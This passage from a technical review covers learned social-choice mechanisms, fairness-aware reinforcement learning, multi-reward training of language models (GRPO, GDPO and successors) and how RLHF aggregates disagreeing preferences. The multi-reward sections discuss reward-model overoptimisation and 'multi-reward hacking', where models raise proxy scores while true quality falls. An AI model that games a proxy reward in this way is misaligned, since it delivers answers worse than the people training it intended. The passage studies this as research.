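The learned rule lost its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule when starting coins were most unequal, winning 47% of votes. The human referees were former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. These referees gave poor players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

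The fourth rival shows that the learned rule depends heavily on the simulated players used in training. Koster and colleagues trained it the same way, but on players that maximised their own returns instead of imitating humans. When starting coins were unequal, it paid out mainly to the three poor players. Rich human players soon stopped contributing, which left everybody worse off. When all players started with the same amount, this rule was about as popular as the one trained on imitated humans.

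### Is a vote a good proxy?

Saetra et al. (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name "Democratic AI" and describe the method as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. Tacchetti and colleagues agree that a vote count leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership, all of which matter in a democracy.

Koster et al. and the later review also warn that majority voting can harm minorities. Koster et al. consider this less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players are the majority. But the rule that neglected the rich player lost votes only because that player could withhold contributions the others needed, so a minority with nothing to withhold would not have that protection.

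People who know that a planner will learn from their behaviour could also act differently to influence its rule. Finding a good rule requires good models of people, but the data for those models come from people playing under other, possibly worse rules. Tacchetti and colleagues' HCMD-zero method starts with a random rule, collects votes, retrains the simulated players and the planner, and repeats. After about seven rounds, its rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

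### Language models as taxpayers

Recent simulations use language models in place of workers trained from scratch. In *LLM Economist* (2025), the models play workers with different backgrounds and opinions, such as entrepreneurs who dislike redistribution and public servants who accept moderate taxes. A planner proposes changes to the US federal tax schedule, then gives the workers a "tax year" to adapt before proposing more. *TaxAgent* (2025) uses a language model as the planner and reports that it improved equality without greatly reducing productivity. Research has since moved towards simulating whole communities. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) builds on a literature that includes EconSimulacra, a 2026 platform for simulating social and economic systems with language-model agents.

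Language-model workers with opinions can object to a tax for reasons other than its effect on their income, unlike the workers in Gather-Trade-Build. But a language model playing an entrepreneur may not behave like a real one. Koster and colleagues' results suggest that such differences matter, because a planner trained on the wrong kind of player learned a rule that failed with real people. A tax that works on language-model taxpayers therefore needs a similar test on humans.

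### Fair-PPO and who bears the cost

Taxes correct inequality after people have earned their income. Fair-PPO, which La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues present in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, instead changes how the agents learn to earn it. It penalises differences in reward between agents with and without a sensitive attribute, such as a disability. For the simplest fairness rule, which requires equal average rewards, the method subtracts $\lambda$ times the following penalty from PPO's usual objective:

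$$\alpha\,\big|\bar G_1 - \bar G_0\big| + \beta\,\big|\bar V_1 - \bar V_0\big|$$

The backward-looking part compares the average rewards $\bar G$ that the two groups collected in the last episode. The forward-looking part compares the average future rewards $\bar V$ that the agents' own networks predict. If the groups collected 10 and 6 and the predictions are 8 and 7, the penalty is 2.5 at $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$. (The experiments also rescale both parts.)

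As written, the backward-looking part would have no gradient in a standard implementation, because an episode's rewards are fixed numbers once the episode is over. It would therefore give the algorithm no information about which actions to change. This may be one reason why La Malfa and colleagues found no clear relationship between the size of either weight and the fairness of the result. Yu and colleagues' penalty for lending avoids the problem by lowering the advantage of particular decisions.

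Their first test is a game called Allelopathic Harvest, in which some agents prefer red berries and others blue. Agents can plant, ripen and eat berries or get in each other's way. Half of the agents in each camp can move only every other turn, and this slowness is the sensitive attribute. The table shows the four fairest settings in an early version of the paper:

| $\alpha$, $\beta$ | Change in reward, faster agents | Change in reward, slower agents |
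|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25 | −56% | −53% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | −52% | −50% |
| 1, 1 | −47% | −47% |
| 0.25, 0.25 | −45% | −44% |

The gap between the groups shrank by up to 50–60%, but the slower agents lost almost as large a share of their reward as the faster ones. If the faster agents started with 10 and the slower ones with 6, the changes in the first row would leave them with 4.4 and 2.8. The gap would fall by 60%, but the slower agents would lose more than half of their reward and their earnings would rise only from 60% to 64% of what the faster agents earned. This loss violates the no-harm principle from the lending experiments.

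The 2026 version adds HospitalSim, where three agents direct patients to wards, assign escorts and move doctors around. The fairness penalty concerns the patients, some of whom have impaired mobility and need an escort. The table compares Fair-PPO with ordinary PPO and two earlier fairness methods, FEN and SOTO, on days when 300 patients arrive:

| Method | Patients treated per day | Reward gap between patient groups |
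|---|---|---|
| Fair-PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.25$ | 69 | 5.31 |
| Fair-PPO, $\alpha = 0.25$, $\beta = 0.5$ | 106 | 6.62 |
| PPO | 106 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, $\alpha = 0.25$, $\beta = 0.25$ | 106 | 6.98 |
| SOTO | 240 | 9.10 |
| FEN | 223 | 11.76 |

The fairest setting cut the gap by 22% but treated 35% fewer patients than ordinary PPO, and another setting slightly widened the gap. These differences may not be due to the penalty. Ordinary PPO treated only 64 patients a day in a second comparison, which grouped patients by priority, so its results varied between comparisons about as much as they differed from the fairest setting's.

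SOTO treated more than twice as many patients as any version of Fair-PPO. Patients with impaired mobility might well prefer a hospital that treats 80% of arrivals to one that treats 23%, even if the gap is larger at the first.

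## Language models trained on several rewards and for people who disagree

Koster and colleagues' planner learned from how people voted. Developers of language models do something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the replies to fit a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference between the two scores matters:

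$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

If 80% of people prefer the first answer, the fitted scores differ by about 1.39. The developers then train the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Penalizing this divergence has the same purpose as Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

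A single score is often not enough to train a language model, because developers may want answers that are correct, brief and in a set format, and the model's users may want different things from it.

### Rewards that help only up to a point

A reward model is only a proxy for answer quality, so answers can eventually get worse as their scores rise. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied this problem for combinations of rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a real person's reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used an average of several other automatic measures of text quality instead.

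When the model trained on either reward alone, quality rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. The pair of reward scores that gave the best quality also differed from the scores at which quality peaked in the separate runs, because the rewards are correlated and raising one tends to change the other. A designer who tests each reward separately may therefore choose the wrong scores at which to stop training.

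Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to the original while holding each reward at its turning point $\theta_i$:

$$\min_\pi \; \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i^\pi = \theta_i \text{ for every } i$$

The Lagrange multipliers can be negative here, so a reward below its target gets a positive weight and one above its target gets a negative weight that pushes it back down. This method gave better quality than the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, and its results held up better when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% too high or too low made the results worse.

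Finding the turning points requires a measure of true quality, which designers often lack. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the computation needed with a search that adjusts the targets during a single training run. The range of workable targets was small, though, so the search may have started close to a good pair. They used only two rewards and one set of conversations.

### How GRPO loses information

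Much recent training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). PPO needs an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect, whereas GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_j$ more likely. With several rewards, developers usually add them up and then apply the formula to the totals.

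Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a January paper from the chip company NVIDIA, show what this loses. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can pass or fail two tests. If one answer fails both tests and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference, so passing two tests earns no more credit than passing one. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds up the results:

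$$A_j = \sum_k \frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

| Total rewards of the two answers | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

A final step rescales the advantages across all prompts in the batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

GDPO can also distinguish answers with equal total rewards. Suppose one answer passes only test A, two pass only test B and a fourth passes neither. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, +0.5. GDPO gives +0.63 to the answer that passed test A and +0.37 to the two that passed test B, because passing A was rarer. But GDPO does not always separate answers with equal totals. In the paper's example, two answers pass only the first test and a third passes only the second. With equal weights, the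 two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel out, so GDPO gives every answer an advantage of zero, as GRPO does.

In a test of calling software tools, the smallest model's accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the required format 81% of the time with GDPO and 76% with GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 do, also keeps totals of 1 and 2 distinct, but the model trained that way never learned the format in the same test.

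Liu and colleagues also trained three models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). On five sets of problems, models trained with GDPO gave fewer overlong answers than those trained with GRPO in all 15 comparisons and were more accurate in ten. On AIME, a hard American school competition, all three models were less accurate after training with either method than before.

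### Making the easy reward depend on the hard one

Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. Under both methods, the model learned to be brief within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy dropped. Halving the weight on length barely changed the share of overlong answers, and the share clearly rose only when the weight fell to a quarter.

A more effective change was to give the length reward only to correct answers, much as the budget in Craftax credited the game reward only to agents that stayed within their limit. The table shows AIME results for the model DeepSeek-R1-7B:

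| Further training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With both changes, the model was more accurate than before training and still exceeded the limit far less often. Adjusting the weight on length then had a more predictable effect. NVIDIA's researchers therefore advise developers to make easy rewards conditional on hard ones before using weights to set priorities.

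An unconditional length reward can also reinforce wrong answers. If every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only by length, so the shortest gets the highest advantage. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes training runs with length penalties in which both answer length and accuracy suddenly collapsed.

Other developers have taken up GDPO. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), for instance, uses it to combine seven rewards for a model that reasons about videos.

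### Shifting weight to what the model has not yet learned

A drawback of separate normalisation is that it magnifies tiny differences. Suppose one answer scores 1.00 for format and 0.3 for correctness, and another scores 0.99 and 0.8. GDPO normalises each pair of scores to ±0.71. These values cancel, so the model doesn't learn to prefer the second answer, even though it is much more correct.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) weights each reward by its coefficient of variation across the batch, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. A format reward with a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has a coefficient of about 0.02. A correctness reward with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 has a coefficient of 2, so it gets about 99% of the weight. The gains were modest. On tool calling, SAW raised GDPO's accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% for one model and from 35.6%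 to 36.6% for a larger one, where GDPO alone had done worse than GRPO. SAW added less than 3% to training time, while an earlier method that compares the rewards' gradients more than doubled it.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, instead reduce a reward's weight as it approaches its maximum. If $s_k$ is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range, their method, SA-MRPO, uses the weight

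$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1-s_k)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how strongly the method reacts and is not the discount factor. If format is at 95% and correctness at 40%, $\gamma = 0.75$ gives correctness more than six times the weight of format.

They compared several methods on a model that had to give correct and short answers. DVAO, another method in the table, weights each reward by how much it varies within a group of answers. Average accuracy covers four sets of mathematics problems, including AIME:

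| Further training | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 8.3% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 22.2% | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 11.1% | 508 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 25.6% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9% | 28.3% | 856 |

SA-MRPO was the only method to raise average accuracy, and its answers were 61% shorter than the original model's. But accuracy on AIME, the hardest set, fell from 50% to 28%. Part of its lead over GDPO reflects a different compromise between accuracy and length, since GDPO's answers were much shorter.

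A reward can stay low for reasons that training cannot fix, such as an unreliable judge or a task beyond the model's ability. SA-MRPO would keep giving such a reward a high weight. It also has no constraint to stop a reward the model has already mastered from declining.

Two autumn papers pursue the same idea. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) shift weight towards rewards that lag behind, fluctuate or have stopped improving. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) balances the strength of the training signal between rewards that often differ within a group and those that rarely do.

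These methods resemble Park and colleagues' max-min controller, which shifts weight to the lanes with the longest waits. Unlike a lane of waiting drivers, however, a neglected reward may matter less than the others. Designers therefore still need to set priorities, and SAW lets them do so by multiplying its weights by fixed weights they choose.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the summed reward but divides it by a number that depends on how strongly the rewards are correlated. In the two-answer example, the divisor is 1 when only one test separates the answers and 2 when both do. The advantages are therefore ±0.5 in both cases, and passing the second test again earns no extra credit. The method still did better than GDPO at writing code. With the largest model, it solved an average of 51.5% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO.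 With the three smaller models, GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO. Distinguishing a total of 1 from a total of 2 may therefore matter less than the NVIDIA paper suggests.

None of these techniques makes the combined reward the right one. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking as a fault of the combined reward, which occurs when any policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than some policy that scores worse on it. The agent that gave up customer satisfaction to serve more meals is an example, although both of its rewards measured something people wanted.

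### Why one reward model fails a minority

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone agrees on what a good answer is. Suppose 80% of the people comparing answers prefer an upbeat tone and choose the more upbeat answer 90% of the time. The other 20% prefer a plain tone and choose the more upbeat answer only 10% of the time. In the pooled data, people choose the upbeat answer in 74% of comparisons, so a single reward model scores upbeat answers 1.05 higher than plain ones. A model fitted only to the minority's choices would score them 2.20 lower.

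Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that some mismatch is unavoidable. If a group supplies a share $\eta$ of the comparisons, the distance between the pooled reward model's parameters and those that fit the group is at least

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta)}{4D}$$

$D$ is a limit on the size of the features that describe an answer, and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the difference between their preferences, and the minimum mismatch is four times as large for a 20% minority as for the 80% majority.

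A second theorem gives a lower bound on how much the group loses compared with a language model trained for that group alone. (The outlined proof squares the distance above, but the published bound does not square $\epsilon(1-\eta)$, so the bound's exact size may be wrong.) Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for single reward models, but the difficulty is more general. If two groups would be best served by different language models, no single language model can be ideal for both, whatever reward it trains on, so a designer can only decide how to divide the loss between them.

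### Several reward models and a max-min objective

Their alternative fits one reward model per group without asking anyone which group they belong to. The designer chooses the number of groups and starts with that many models. The algorithm assigns each person to the model that best predicts that person's choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It requires data showing which comparisons came from the same person.

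The language model then trains on the max-min objective, which considers only the worst-off group:

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}[r_u(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the group $u$ with the lowest score and updates the language model with PPO to raise that group's reward.

In a first test, GPT-2 wrote film reviews. The 80% majority wanted positive reviews and the 20% minority wanted short ones. Training on a single reward model produced reviews that were positive but too long, while max-min training produced reviews that were positive and short. The test was easy because neither group objected to what the other wanted.

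Larger tests used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing the people who compared answers. As the majority grew from half of the users to ten elevenths, a single reward model's accuracy in predicting the minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%, worse than guessing. The new method sorted all the simulated users into the right groups within four rounds. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's, judged by the tastes of two groups:

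| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, A twice as large | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward model, A ten times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% |

Max-min training gave much better results for group B and almost the same results for group A. However, the max-min model appears to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the baseline in the second row is the fairest comparison. In two other pairs of groups, max-min training beat that baseline by only one to three points, which amounts to one or two answers on the 50-prompt test.

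Bradley-Terry scores also have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every score in group A's reward model leaves all its predictions unchanged, but group A would then look better off and might never receive an update. A designer therefore has to put the groups' scores on a common scale before comparing them. Mandal and Gan made a similar objection to the Gini function.

### Four ways to count the same preferences

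Max-min also ignores how many people are in each group. For example, suppose that 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table compares max-min with three alternatives. The max-min result assumes that everyone values a first choice at 2, a second at 1 and a third at 0.

| Rule | Answers the model gives |
|---|---|
| Standard RLHF without a KL penalty | Always B |
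| Nash learning from human feedback | Always A |
| Proportional | A 60% of the time, B 40% |
| Max-min on average values | A 33% of the time, B 67% |

If the larger group grew to 99%, max-min would still give B two thirds of the time.

Standard RLHF picks B because a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by how often each one beats the others on average, as a Borda count does. B always beats C and sometimes beats A, so it wins even though 60% of people like A best. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that RLHF can still follow majority preferences if just one person judges each pair of answers.

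Nash learning aims for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. This also works when preferences are circular, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But if 51% of people prefer one of two answers and 49% prefer the other, both RLHF and Nash learning produce a policy that always gives the majority's answer.

The KL penalty softens this less than one might expect. If 80% of people prefer the first of two answers and the original model gives both equally often, the model trained at $\beta = 0.1$ favours the first by about a million to one. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard training can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude. The penalty keeps the model near the original and preserves variety in its answers, and the paper's method weights these two effects separately. With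 a weight of 1 on variety, the model would give the first answer 80% of the time.

### Giving each group its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want the probability of each answer to reflect the share of people who like it best. Picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite answer does this exactly. Economists call this rule random dictatorship, and nobody can gain under it by lying about their favourite. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a rule that resists manipulation.

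Pairwise comparisons don't reveal everyone's favourite, since different populations can produce the same comparisons, but they do set limits. In the example, only 40% of people prefer B to A, so B can be the favourite of at most 40%. The limit is 60% for A and zero for C, because nobody prefers C to B. The algorithm gives each answer a probability in proportion to its limit $u_i$:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}, \qquad u_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(y_i \text{ preferred to } y_j)$$

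Here the limits add up to 1 and match the true shares. Usually they add up to more, and some groups get less than their share. With $M$ possible answers, no method that relies on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its share.

The rule limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. For example, a group with 20% of the population can never push its favourite answer above 60%. Kim and colleagues also prove that no rule can be proportional and still always choose an answer that a majority prefers to each alternative, because the second requirement leaves no share for anyone outside the majority.

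One test of the method used the rankings that 1,297 people gave to 20 films. People preferred RLHF's recommendation over a random film 78% of the time, but RLHF never recommended some groups' favourites. Under the proportional rule, people preferred the recommendation 60% of the time, a relative drop of 23%, but every group's favourite appeared at least 49% as often as the group's share would imply. An adjustable version moves gradually between RLHF and the proportional rule.

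The evidence from language models is weaker. When a model had to name a favourite colour, the proportional version beat the original model in 62% of comparisons, while a standard method, direct preference optimisation, beat it in 86%. Yet the worst-served group still got only 9% of its share. In tests on style and level of expertise, the proportional version lost less than one percentage point and represented the worst-served groups somewhat better. The experiments again used GPT-4.1 in place of people.

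Proportional answers are fair only on average. A chatbot that uses the majority's style 60% of the time gives members of the minority the wrong style in most of their conversations. Personalisation avoids this when people can receive different answers, but not for a public statement that everyone has to share. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that methods for diverse groups change whose preferences count but do not necessarily fix how they combine those preferences. Contributors who understand a method can also influence it through the labels they give.

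None of these rules addresses how the labellers are chosen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that labels pooled from unrepresentative contractors do not represent society's preferences, whatever rule a developer applies. A max-min or proportional model could treat every group of contractors fairly and still neglect people the developer never asked.

*Position* (2026), subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", objects to treating preferences as the standard at all. It argues that even consistent and locally accepted preferences can harm a society, and that a fair procedure among people who hold them may endorse the harm. It proposes a fixed floor of commitments that no group's preferences can override. The objection applies especially to max-min, because a small group with cruel preferences would count as much as any other. A floor would exclude such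 preferences, but whoever sets it would have to decide which ones to exclude, including some that many people hold.
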